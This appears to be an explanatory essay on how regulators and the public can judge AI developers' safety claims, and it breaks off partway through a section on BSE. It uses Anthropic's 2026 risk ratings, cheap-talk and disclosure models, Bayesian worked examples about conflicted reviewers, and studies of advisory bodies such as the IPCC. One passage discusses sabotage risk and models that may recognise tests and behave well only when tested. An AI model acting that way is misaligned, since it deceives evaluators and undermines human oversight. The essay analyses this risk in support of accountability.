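# How regulators and the public judge whether AI developers' safety claims can be believed

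## Safety claims, who makes them and who has to judge them

An AI safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps a stated risk within a stated limit. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish such claims when they release a model, and some also publish them between releases. Regulators, customers and the public have to decide how much to believe, mostly without seeing the evidence, because the companies hold the test results, the unreleased versions of their models and the records of how their own staff use them. The law settles little of this so far. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at their 2023 Bletchley Park summit, found that most risk management by developers was still voluntary.

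Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes a typical safety claim. It rates as "very low" the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do the work of whole research teams could speed up weapons research, or AI research itself, enough to upset the balance of power between nations. If the model also had dangerous goals, it might do the harm itself. Anthropic bases its rating on the argument that Opus 4.6 cannot yet do the work of such teams.

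The evidence for the premise is more mixed. On the hard portion of a standard programming test, the model solved about 21 of 45 problems on average. On one of Anthropic's internal suites of AI research tasks, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so that suite can barely measure its limits any more. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold below which Anthropic had ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer had set that threshold by judgement. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and found the pace fairly steady, but said it had low confidence in that finding. It also asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with better tooling, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so.

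To accept "very low" on this basis, a reader has to believe that the tests capture the ability in question, that Anthropic tried hard enough to bring it out, that sixteen employees could judge the matter and felt free to answer either way, and that no contrary result stayed unpublished. The meaning of "very low" is also unclear, because Anthropic gives no figure and writes that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with the rating but found the published evidence inadequate to establish it. According to a Benzinga story on Webull, by August Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

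### Four sorts of claim

Anthropic's February report rates four catastrophic risks, and not all of the ratings rest on the same sort of claim. The rating for automated research rests on the claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, which is hard to prove. The tester has to give the model good tools and good prompting, and should also test a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Outsiders can provide some of the evidence, since anyone can test a public model. An outsider who gets the model to do the dangerous task disproves the claim, but one who fails may only have lacked the means to succeed.

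Capability claims also tend to expire. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. From then on, the developer is making a safeguard claim, which is that the model may be capable of harm but the protections hold. Anthropic's rating for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low but not negligible", is mostly a safeguard claim. The company concedes that Opus 4.6 has extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and relies on real-time conversation filters, vetting of users exempted from the filters, bounties for people who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model.

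A safeguard claim needs to be backed by the results of determined attacks and a complete account of where the protections are switched on. Outsiders can produce some of the attack results, but the account has to come from the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People attacking the public product during those months would have had little chance of discovering this.

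Another claim is that the model does not pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic discusses this as the risk of sabotage, in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models and its training methods give little reason to expect such goals, that its tests found no coherent dangerous goals, that the model cannot undermine those tests, and that it has little capacity for complex hidden reasoning. Anthropic holds nearly all the evidence, which consists of the model's behaviour in staged situations, studies of its internal workings and logs of its use inside the company. In a separate report on sabotage, Anthropic put this risk too at "very low but not negligible".

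The developer may not have the decisive evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaved well only when it detected a test would produce the same test results as a harmless one. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) accepted the rating but warned that awareness of testing may have weakened the results.

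A compliance claim, that the company follows its own policy, is the least technical of the four. Checking it requires dates, minutes, decision records and staff testimony, and outsiders see almost none of these unless the company or an employee discloses them. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls it found in 2024, after the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that every shortfall posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have been sensible, but it shows that a company can rewrite the rules it promises to follow, which weakens compliance claims generally.

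### The documents and the parties

Developers make these claims in four main kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model and describes its tests and their results. A risk report is an argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose. Anthropic's covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use, and the company plans a new one every three to six months. A safety framework is a published policy setting out which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

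A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a safety framework requires stronger measures. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets one for automated AI research. The company will treat it as crossed if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly in part because of that automation. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The developer therefore sets the standard, argues that it has met it, and is the first to judge that argument.

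Other parties come in after that, and they see much less.

- Developers train the models, test them and publish the claims.
- Outside evaluators, such as METR and the British organisation Apollo Research, test models or review safety evidence without being part of the developer.
- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members, among them the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, belong to a network that has since dropped "safety" from its name.
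- Regulators write and enforce binding rules.
- The public uses the models and bears much of the harm if a claim is wrong.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps the field as the basis for a simulation, and the map shows how little regulators and buyers can observe. Developers see their own user data and the results of their internal attack tests. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they act on public scores, technical reports, audits, incident reports and news coverage. Buyers use test scores as a proxy for qualities they cannot assess themselves. Economists call such a product a credence good. The usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment, where the customer may never learn whether the work was necessary.

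Government testers also have their own aims. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from a network of institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It gives building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI as reasons for the network's work. An institute with those aims can still test honestly, but it has a stake in the result.

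### Competence and candour

How far a safety claim deserves belief depends on the competence and candour of the people behind it. They need the skill, time and access to know whether it is true, and they must be both free and inclined to report what they found. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers treat these qualities separately. Reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests mislead. They must also have incentives to be candid rather than write what Anthropic would like to read, and no conflicts of interest.

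Developers usually have the access needed to assess their own systems, but their impartiality is suspect. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, judged in its work on AI accountability that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, but that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that company statements benefit from insider access but lack the credibility of a disinterested source, while outside assessors may be disinterested but often lack the access they need to assess risk.

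An evaluator with no financial tie to the developer has one less reason to soften a finding, but no more information about the model. An unpaid academic with an ordinary customer account is about as independent as anyone can be, yet cannot see the developer's internal logs or examine the model without its safeguards.

Outsiders catch things that insiders miss, but this benefit comes from having different people look, so a well-paid contractor can supply it as well as a volunteer can. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders bring fresh perspectives and guard against groupthink. They cite British and American government testers who found problems that developers then fixed before release. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also lists extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment.

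The two kinds of failure look alike from outside but need different remedies. A mistaken "very low" might come from a weak test or from a result that somebody left out. Better access and better methods help with a weak test, but even an honest reviewer will be wrong if the model behaves differently under testing. Omission is a problem of candour, and more testing skill does not solve it when the reviewer sees only what the company hands over. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credited Anthropic with revealing alarming things in its August report that it did not have to disclose. He called the report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version have to decide whether to presume that.

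### Kinds of conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives someone a reason to report something other than what they find. A person can have one and still report honestly. Seven kinds recur among people who judge AI safety claims.

| Tie to the developer | How it could bend a report | Example or proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The evaluator wants the next contract | Apollo Research charges market rates but refuses pay that depends on the outcome |
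| Grants, donations and investments | The evaluator's budget depends on goodwill | Apollo Research takes none from organisations it evaluates |
| Donated computing | Research would shrink or cost more without it | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free model access from them |
| Shares | Bad news lowers the reviewer's own wealth | Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in it |
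| Past or hoped-for employment | Loyalty to old colleagues, or an eye on a job | Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for moves in both directions |
| Other business | A harsh finding endangers consulting income | Brundage and colleagues want auditing kept strictly apart from consulting |
| Dependence on continued access | The developer can decline to cooperate next time | Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms |

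The entries for the two evaluators come from Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and METR's page about its funding. Anthropic's rules for reviewers also cover family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes, which matter in a field where many of the experts know one another.

A rule against paying auditors for a favourable result is simple to write, but Brundage and colleagues point out that it leaves the larger incentive in place, since an auditor may still expect future work to depend on pleasing the client. They note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. With so few frontier developers to audit, a specialist firm could hardly stay below that threshold. Anthropic's policy is looser. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team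 whose revenue, reputation and success depend *entirely* on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic also picks the reviewers itself, subject to the approval of a trust that forms part of its governance.

Share ownership is a harder problem, because many of the people who understand frontier models best own part of a company that makes them. Excluding them all might make audits more candid but leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and let others take part if they disclose what they own.

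No funding rule can remove an outside evaluator's dependence on developers for access. METR refuses money from AI companies and even donations from employees of frontier developers, but its reviews of Anthropic's reports drew on material that only Anthropic could provide.

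## What a claim from an interested party can prove: models from economics and probability

Regulators and the public have to act on claims from developers who know more than they do and would gain from a particular conclusion. Economists have modelled this kind of situation since the early 1980s. Their models assume that each side understands the other's motives and reasons well about them, so the results hold for careful listeners, while real listeners often learn less.

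### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it takes no money or effort and the listener cannot verify it. A developer's rating of a risk as "very low", with no figure attached, is close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model, in which an informed speaker sends a message and a listener then makes a decision that affects them both.

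Let the speaker be a developer and the private fact be the safety of its model, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The listener wants to estimate it correctly. The developer wants the estimate to come out too high by a fixed amount, b. If θ is the true safety and a is the listener's estimate, each side loses the square of the distance from what it wants:

- listener's loss: (a − θ)²
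- developer's loss: (a − θ − b)²

Wolitzky (2024) solves this version in *Lecture 4*, for students at MIT. A developer would not stay fully honest if listeners believed its claims. Suppose b = 0.1 and listeners believe any number they hear. A developer whose model stood at 0.5 would claim 0.6. If listeners expected this and subtracted 0.1, the developer would claim 0.7. Whatever the discount, the developer gains by exaggerating slightly more.

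A vaguer message can survive, because the next message up may push the estimate too high even for the developer's taste. Suppose that there are only two messages, "low" and "high", with a dividing line at x. A listener who hears "low" estimates x/2, the middle of that range, and one who hears "high" estimates (1 + x)/2. The line holds only if a developer standing exactly on it does not care which message it sends. The estimate it would like, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

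x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b.

At b = 0.1 the line falls at 0.3, and the listener's two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer at 0.2 would like an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "low". A developer at 0.4 would like 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high". A line at the midpoint, 0.5, would not hold, because the estimates would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and a developer at 0.45, which would like 0.55, would say "high" despite being below the line. So the developer can credibly convey only whether it is below or above 0.3.

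The line reaches zero at b = 0.25. At that bias or any larger one, every developer says "high", so the word carries no information. A smaller bias allows more detail. Three messages are possible when b is below 1/12, and at b = 0.05 they are "below 0.13", "0.13 to 0.47" and "above 0.47". The ranges widen towards the top, so a speaker who wants to look good can be more exact about bad news than about good news. Sobel and Crawford proved that credible talk always divides into ranges, for a wider class of preferences than the squared losses used here. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

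The developer's bias hurts the developer too. With b = 0.1, the listener's average squared error is about 0.083 with no message and about 0.031 with the two credible messages. The developer's average loss is that error plus b², so it also does better when the listener learns more. Before it knows how its model will turn out, a developer would therefore gain from some way to commit itself to telling the truth.

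All this assumes that a developer with a dangerous model wants a lower rating than one with a safe model. That might be true of a company that fears accidents and lawsuits. But if a company wants the top rating whatever the facts, the assumption fails, and Sobel (2007) points out in *Cheap Talk* that talk is useless in such cases. His examples include sellers' claims about quality.

A comparison may be believable even when it comes from an interested party. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and doesn't care which, and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, listeners might believe a developer that said its safeguards against hacking were weaker than those against bioweapons, even if they discounted what it said about either alone. Wolitzky doubts that the result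 is robust, because a seller with a slight preference for selling one of the goods might recommend it even if it were worse.

Penalties for false statements also give speakers a reason to be truthful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a speaker who is penalized for departing from the truth, and shows that more information can then reach the listener. But a penalty requires a statement definite enough to be false, and it would be hard to prosecute anyone for calling a risk "very low".

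### Claims that come with proof

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) assume instead that a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie, either because buyers can check any statement or because the law forbids false ones.

Grossman imagines a seller who knows how many apples are in a box that holds between 0 and 100. If the label gives no number, the buyer should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. Grossman deliberately made the case hard by assuming that buyer and seller never meet again. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman or a regulated firm that chooses which data to show.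 The buyer or regulator adopts what he calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

The AI developer with the safest model would publish its results first, so that nobody mistook its model for an average one. The remaining models would then be worse on average, which would give the developer of the next-safest model a reason to publish, and so on until only the developer with the worst model had nothing to gain by publishing. A careful reader should therefore treat silence as bad news. If a developer publishes its tests for hacking but omits those for bioweapons, it gives readers reason to conclude that the bioweapons results were poor.

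Sobel adds that the sequence starts only if speakers can prove that they are *at least* as good as they say, and that proof that they are *no better* than some level is not enough. Tests for dangerous capabilities prove danger much more easily than safety, so a developer with a safe model may be unable to prove that it is safe, in which case its silence means little.

Silence is also ambiguous when the developer may have no evidence. Milgrom assumed that the buyer could detect any withholding, and set aside the case where outsiders do not know how much data the seller has. Suppose, on the same scale from 0 to 1, that one developer in four has run no tests and cannot prove it. Every developer with results below 1/3 can then safely stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no results, and their models average 1/2. The other half are hiding results that average 1/6. A careful reader who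 cannot tell them apart has to rate them all at 1/3, which is too high for those hiding results. If developers had to register their tests before running them, readers could separate the two groups.

Publishing can also do harm. Describing how a model helps with a pathogen might help an attacker, and describing how a filter works might help people get round it. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 0.1 on the same scale, all developers below 0.2 keep quiet and a fair rating for silence is 0.1. In an extreme case that Grossman considers, disclosure costs more than the whole difference in value between the best product and the worst. Buyers then cannot tell sellers apart without some other device, such as a guarantee. The same difficulty arises when a developer removes material from an outside review on security grounds.

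Long documents let a developer be selective without hiding anything. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only some of the facts, so the seller presents the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the weakest fact presented. Someone who reads three headline results out of twelve can assume that the other nine are no better than the weakest of the three, but only if they know that there were twelve.

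The theory also requires readers to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people are. In its laboratory game, senders could reveal or withhold private information, and receivers had to act on what was or wasn't disclosed. Participants earned cash, partly based on how they and others played. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

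The public gets hardly any such feedback about AI. A person who reads too much into a system card's silence, or too little, will probably never find out. Receivers in the game also had an easier task because they knew there was something to disclose, while a reader of a system card may not notice that a test is missing. Even a minority of trusting readers can make silence worthwhile for a developer. If a third of the audience took silence to mean average safety, and each developer cared about its average rating, every developer in the bottom quarter for safety would do best to say nothing.

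A VoxEU article that cites the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could do that by listing the tests it expects for each type of model and marking those a developer has left out.

Guarantees can replace proof when proof costs too much. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. The client can see who won without having to judge the lawyer's skill. Guarantees work best when the buyer can see the failure and the seller can afford to pay for it. No developer could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, so a promise to do so would prove little. Bounties for breaking safeguards are a better signal, because a developer with weak filters should expect to pay out more often.

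The distinction between claims that outsiders can check and those they cannot entered AI policy largely through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. AI developers had by then published many ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The paper called instead for verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that evidence can support or undermine. It proposed ten ways to support such claims, including third-party audits, bounties for finding safety problems, shared records of incidents, and more computing power for academics, who could not otherwise check results on large models. Brundage's later work develops the proposal for audits, with rules on access and conflicts of interest.

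### A reviewer's verdict

A second speaker who knows the facts can help the listener a great deal. Wolitzky shows that two fully informed speakers will both tell the truth if the listener responds to any disagreement between them by making a decision they both dislike. He offers this as an illustration and grants that it may not be realistic. Outside reviewers of AI models seldom know as much as the developer, and they may have their own reasons to please it.

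Praise from an interested party can still carry information. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) considers a celebrity who endorses a cosmetic. The manufacturer probably paid for the endorsement, and the celebrity may not use the product. Yet a good product presumably finds endorsers more easily, and a celebrity who praises a bad one may lose some reputation. The praise is more informative if the celebrity would have been less willing to endorse a bad product.

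Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on this. In the form that Milgrom uses, it says:

odds that the model is safe after the verdict = odds before × (chance of that verdict if the model is safe ÷ chance of it if the model is unsafe).

Suppose that 80 per cent of models of a certain type are safe, so that the odds before any review are 4 to 1. An independent reviewer passes 95 per cent of the safe models and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. A reviewer with ties to the developer is more lenient, and passes 99 per cent of the safe models and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. These rates are invented to show the method, and are not measurements of any real reviewer. For 1,000 models, of which 800 are safe, they give:

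| | Independent reviewer | Tied reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed | 760 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Unsafe models passed | 40 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Chance that a passed model is safe | 95% | about 87% |
| Chance that a failed model is safe | 20% | about 9% |

A pass from the independent reviewer multiplies the odds by 4.75, and a pass from the tied reviewer by only 1.65. A fail from the independent reviewer divides the odds by 16, and a fail from the tied reviewer divides them by 40. The tied reviewer's criticism is therefore much stronger evidence than its praise. In this example it is even stronger evidence than the same criticism from an independent reviewer, because a reviewer so reluctant to fail a model must have had a strong reason.

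Regulators should not start hiring tied reviewers just because their criticism is stronger evidence. The tied reviewer passes three times as many unsafe models as the independent reviewer, and it fails only 88 models in 1,000, compared with 200. Its criticism is also stronger evidence only if it almost never fails a safe model. If it failed 2.5 per cent of safe models instead of 1 per cent, a fail from either reviewer would leave the same 20 per cent chance that the model was safe. The weakness of its praise as evidence is less sensitive to such changes, because it follows directly from the high pass rate for unsafe models.

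Passes from three reviewers with ties to the developer would raise confidence that a model is safe to just under 95 per cent, about as high as a single pass from an independent reviewer would. Even that assumes their mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if all three worked from material the developer selected.

A favourable review is weaker evidence if the developer can suppress unfavourable ones. Suppose the developer may hire up to three reviewers with ties to it and publish only a favourable review. About 94 per cent of unsafe models would then get at least one pass, as would practically all safe ones. A reader who knew of this arrangement and saw one favourable review should raise their estimate that the model is safe from 80 per cent to only about 81. If the developer could do the same with independent reviewers, a published pass would raise the estimate to about 89 per cent instead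 of 95. A reader therefore needs to know how many reviews the developer commissioned as well as who wrote the published one.

The same reasoning gives extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest. Wolitzky notes that a speaker who wants to look good can credibly "confess" to being of the lowest type, since no better type would want to imitate the confession. For this reason, Anthropic's acknowledgement in August that its most concrete tests for automated research had begun to saturate is more believable than the rating it accompanied. But an admission deserves this extra weight only if it harms the speaker. Anthropic also disclosed that it had once finished a round of tests three days late, which did it very little harm, and a company could use small confessions like this to make its larger claims sound frank.

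Some interested parties, such as a rival company or a campaign group whose donors worry about AI, may benefit from an alarming result. Their warnings deserve somewhat less weight for that reason, and a statement from them that a model is safe deserves close attention. Other reviewers have interests on both sides, such as an organisation that needs access from developers and grants from people who fear those developers. Their interests don't clearly show whether their criticism or their praise is more credible.

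### What the models leave out

In all the economic models described here, the speaker knows the truth and chooses what to say about it, like Grossman's apple seller, so none of the models covers incompetence. AI developers often do not know the truth about their own models, and in those cases even complete disclosure would pass on their mistakes along with their evidence.

Bayes' rule can account for incompetence through the pass rates. An independent reviewer with only a customer's access might pass 95 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of unsafe ones, because the serious problems are out of reach. A pass from that reviewer raises the reader's belief that the model is safe from 80 per cent to about 83, less than a pass from the tied expert does. A reader who considers only financial ties could therefore trust the less informative review. In practice, the pass rates have to be estimated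 by comparing past verdicts with what later happened, and for rare catastrophes there may be nothing to compare them with.

People can also mislead without meaning to. An employee who has spent two years on a safeguard and owns shares in the company may sincerely think it stronger than it is. The cheap-talk model treats exaggeration as a calculated choice, which penalties could discourage. But penalties don't give people a reason to correct an exaggeration they believe, and their sincerity may make them more persuasive. Disclosure rules do not fully solve this, because such a person may decide in good faith that an awkward result came from a faulty test and leave it out. Outsiders who repeat the analysis from the raw results have a better chance of catching the omission. Experiments can test how far real audiences allow for a speaker's ties to the company.

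In Grossman's model, buyers never return, but developers release new AI models every few months and deal with the same regulators each time. A speaker caught making a false claim loses credibility for the next one, so even a selfish speaker has a reason to be truthful. A reviewer has a reputation to protect with its readers, but also with developers, who may prefer not to invite a harsh critic back.

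Reputation works best for claims that events soon test, such as a promise that a filter blocks a certain type of request. Events rarely test claims about catastrophe so soon. If a developer called its models' risk of catastrophe negligible when it was actually 1 per cent a year, it would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years.

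## Studies of advisory bodies tied to both scientists and governments

Regulators who can neither check a safety claim nor wait for events to test it usually ask experts to judge it, and must then decide how far to trust them. Ties to the developer are one reason to doubt experts, but those on public bodies also have ties to the governments that appoint and pay them, and a government may want a particular answer too. Researchers have studied such bodies since the 1980s, mostly in environmental and food policy. Some argue that an adviser who answers to two sides can be more trustworthy than one who answers to a single side.

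### Answering to two masters

A boundary organisation links science and policy and answers to both scientists and decision-makers. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) starts from research on how scientists distinguish their work from politics. That research had found no fixed method or quality that separates the two. Scientists and officials negotiate the line between them, and US agencies seemed to make better policy when they let it blur a little. Guston accepted this but worried that too much blurring could politicise the science or let experts treat political questions as technical ones.

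*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) gave three conditions for a stabilising body. First, people from both science and government take part, with professionals to mediate between them. Second, they jointly produce things that each side can use for its own purposes, such as a climate forecast that helps a water manager ration supplies and helps a scientist study the ocean. Third, the body is accountable to each side separately, so that it cannot serve one at the other's expense.

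The Health Effects Institute, one of the workshop's cases, took money from the carmakers whose products it studied. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust the industry's research on exhaust fumes, and the science behind the EPA's rules was in dispute. An executive from an engine manufacturer and an EPA official persuaded both sides to pay about $3 million each for a joint institute. The sponsors approved the members of its board, which then appointed the scientific committees without the sponsors' involvement. One committee chose and oversaw the studies. Another criticised the finished work, and the institute published the criticism alongside it.

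Half the institute's money came from the regulated industry, far above the share that other professions regard as safe. It was protected from industry influence because the industry's regulator paid the other half and neither sponsor picked the researchers. But this distance from its sponsors had a drawback. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found the institute's research good but lacking in relevance and timeliness.

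Democrats and Republicans both sat on the board of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, so the office had to write reports that either party could use. Guston thinks this explains why it stayed neutral and respected. A new Republican majority still closed it in 1995, mainly, in Guston's account, as a gesture towards cutting spending.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues argue that people use expert information when they find it relevant and legitimate as well as credible. Information is credible when the audience thinks the science is sound and the source trustworthy, relevant when it bears on a decision the audience faces and arrives in time for it, and legitimate when the audience considers the process that produced it fair to its own views and interests. Because these are the audience's judgements,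 an audience can find a claim credible even when it does not deserve belief. The same researchers presented the finding to a wider readership in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

Advice can fail if it falls seriously short on any of the three. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was written for the countries that had joined the biodiversity treaty, but they had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

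Raising one quality can also lower another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Scientists who exclude officials may study questions that officials don't need answered. Similarly, crop breeders at an international research centre in Mexico worried that involving farmers would spoil their standardised trials, and they produced varieties that didn't taste or store as farmers wanted.

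Changes that make advice more useful sometimes also make it more believable. A forecasting centre for the Pacific islands asked local managers what they needed to know about El Niño, the periodic ocean warming that disrupts rainfall, and used their rainfall and river records in its models. The forecasts became more useful, and local people found them more believable because they described familiar streams and hillsides.

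In Atlantic Canada, a committee deeply embedded in the fisheries department estimated how many cod were left. It used catch records from the large offshore fleet but had no comparable way to include the inshore fishermen, who were reporting smaller and smaller catches. Inshore fishermen complained that the process was unfair and political. The committee's estimates were also wrong, and the cod stock then collapsed. The department later opened its assessments to more people, and Cash and colleagues report that early interviews suggested trust had improved.

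### When advisers act as judges

*The Fifth Branch* (Jasanoff, 1994; first published in 1990) examines how scientific advisers worked with two American agencies, the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It presents the advisers as policymakers in their own right. Evidence on risk is often thin, deadlines are short and a lot of money depends on the result, so experts who interpret the evidence also make choices about values. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) compares cases in which advisers negotiated with an agency and cases in which they judged it.

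The EPA tried both approaches when setting its limit for ozone. In the late 1970s its official advisers criticised the data behind a proposed limit. The agency turned to a second, friendlier committee and argued that some of the disputed points were policy matters on which the first committee had no say. It then faced a lawsuit and considerable criticism. At the next review, the EPA consulted its advisers at least twice and let them discuss borderline questions, such as what counts as an adverse health effect. They eventually supported a method of assessing risk that earlier advisers had objected to. The agency had also improved its analysis by then, so the closer consultation does not fully explain the change.

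The case of Alar, a chemical used on growing fruit, went worse. EPA staff concluded that it posed a significant cancer risk. A scientific panel, acting much like a bench of judges, rejected every animal study the staff had relied on, and the EPA asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run more tests. Those tests apparently confirmed the danger. Meanwhile, environmentalists had come to suspect that the panel was serving the industry's interests. When a campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, published its own alarming assessment, the public believed it over the one the EPA and its panel had endorsed, even though the group's assessment rested partly on studies the panel had discredited. Jasanoff thinks the group was trusted more because it seemed more disinterested.

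She concludes that scientists and officials should work through disputes together, but the scientists should remain visibly separate from the agency. Filling a panel with declared representatives of industry and campaign groups could weaken its power to certify that the science is sound. She prefers that an agency informally choose scientists with a range of outlooks, and admits that this depends on the integrity of the people who choose.

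### What the case studies can and cannot show

These researchers mostly read records, interviewed participants and compared a small number of cases. Cash and colleagues combined a literature review, workshops with practitioners and original research on water, fisheries, crop breeding and El Niño forecasts. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, their 2003 article drew on more than 30 case studies. The unusually thorough water research covered nine counties in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas that share an aquifer, and included more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 county farm advisers.

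These studies do not test their explanations. Guston and colleagues called their workshop a "plausibility probe", meant to find out whether such organisations exist and to suggest hypotheses. The researchers generally knew the outcome of each case before they explained it, and they had no way to separate cause from effect. Nebraska districts with good intermediaries built useful models of the aquifer and some Texas districts without them did not, but farmers and officials who already got along would have found it easier both to have good intermediaries and to build useful models. We cannot tell from these studies how much trust a second line of accountability adds, and Cash and colleagues admit they have no formula for balancing the three qualities.

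The larger problem for anyone judging safety claims is that the studies measure success mostly by whether people accepted and used the advice. Jasanoff counts an FDA panel on sulfites, a food preservative, as a success because the partial ban that followed met no serious opposition. Lack of opposition is a reasonable test of whether a procedure settles disputes, but it does not show whether the panel was right about sulfites.

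### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments formal influence over its scientific reports. Scientists write the reports, but governments approve the outline, nominate authors, elect the scientists who lead the work and comment on drafts. At the end, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until everyone agrees. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary as comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing them line by line (IPCC, 2024).

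In return, the scientists get governments' commitment to the text. A government that has agreed to every sentence will find it awkward to dispute the science later, whether in negotiations or at home. The approval process can also add material as well as remove it. In recent rounds, summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval.

A longer summary can still be a weaker one, since unanimity gives every delegation a veto. After the March 2023 session in Switzerland, news reports collected in Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* said that delegates from countries that produce fossil fuels and meat had lobbied to soften or delete passages about both. In many cases, according to those reports, they won changes that contradicted the evidence. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National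 Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied government comments on the latest summary about cutting emissions and argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can also bias the text.

Readers can compare the summary with the chapters, which governments did not negotiate line by line. This is only a partial remedy because the scientists may later adjust the chapters to fit the summary, though they must list the changes in writing. AI evaluators who let a developer comment on their reports could offer a similar check by publishing both the draft and the final version.

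### BSE and the ministry for beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, spread through British herds in the late 1980s. In March 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught it. The human form, variant CJD, killed more than 170 people in Britain. Throughout those years the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both the safety of beef and the prosperity of its producers.

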